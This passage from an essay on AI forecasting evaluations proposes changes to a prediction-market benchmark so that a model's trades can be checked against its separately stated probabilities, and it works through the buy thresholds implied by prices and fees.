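The World Cup study described earlier comes closer to a test, because each model both forecast the matches and chose its own stakes. Prediction Arena could provide a better test with two small changes. Just before each trade, the researchers would copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy how likely the event is, so that the question couldn't influence the trade. They would also have to tell the models to hold every contract until it settles, so that a purchase could only be a bet on the event.

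If Yes and No each cost 51 cents plus a fee of 1.75 cents, then to maximize its average profit a model should buy Yes when its probability of Yes is above 52.75 percent, buy No when it is below 47.25 percent, and otherwise not trade. A model that traded on every small difference between its probability and the market price would fail this test, even if it always picked the right side. A model might also pass without trading for weeks. Whether or not the model makes money, researchers could check across many markets whether it buys Yes more often as its stated probability rises relative to the price, and whether it stops trading between the two thresholds.
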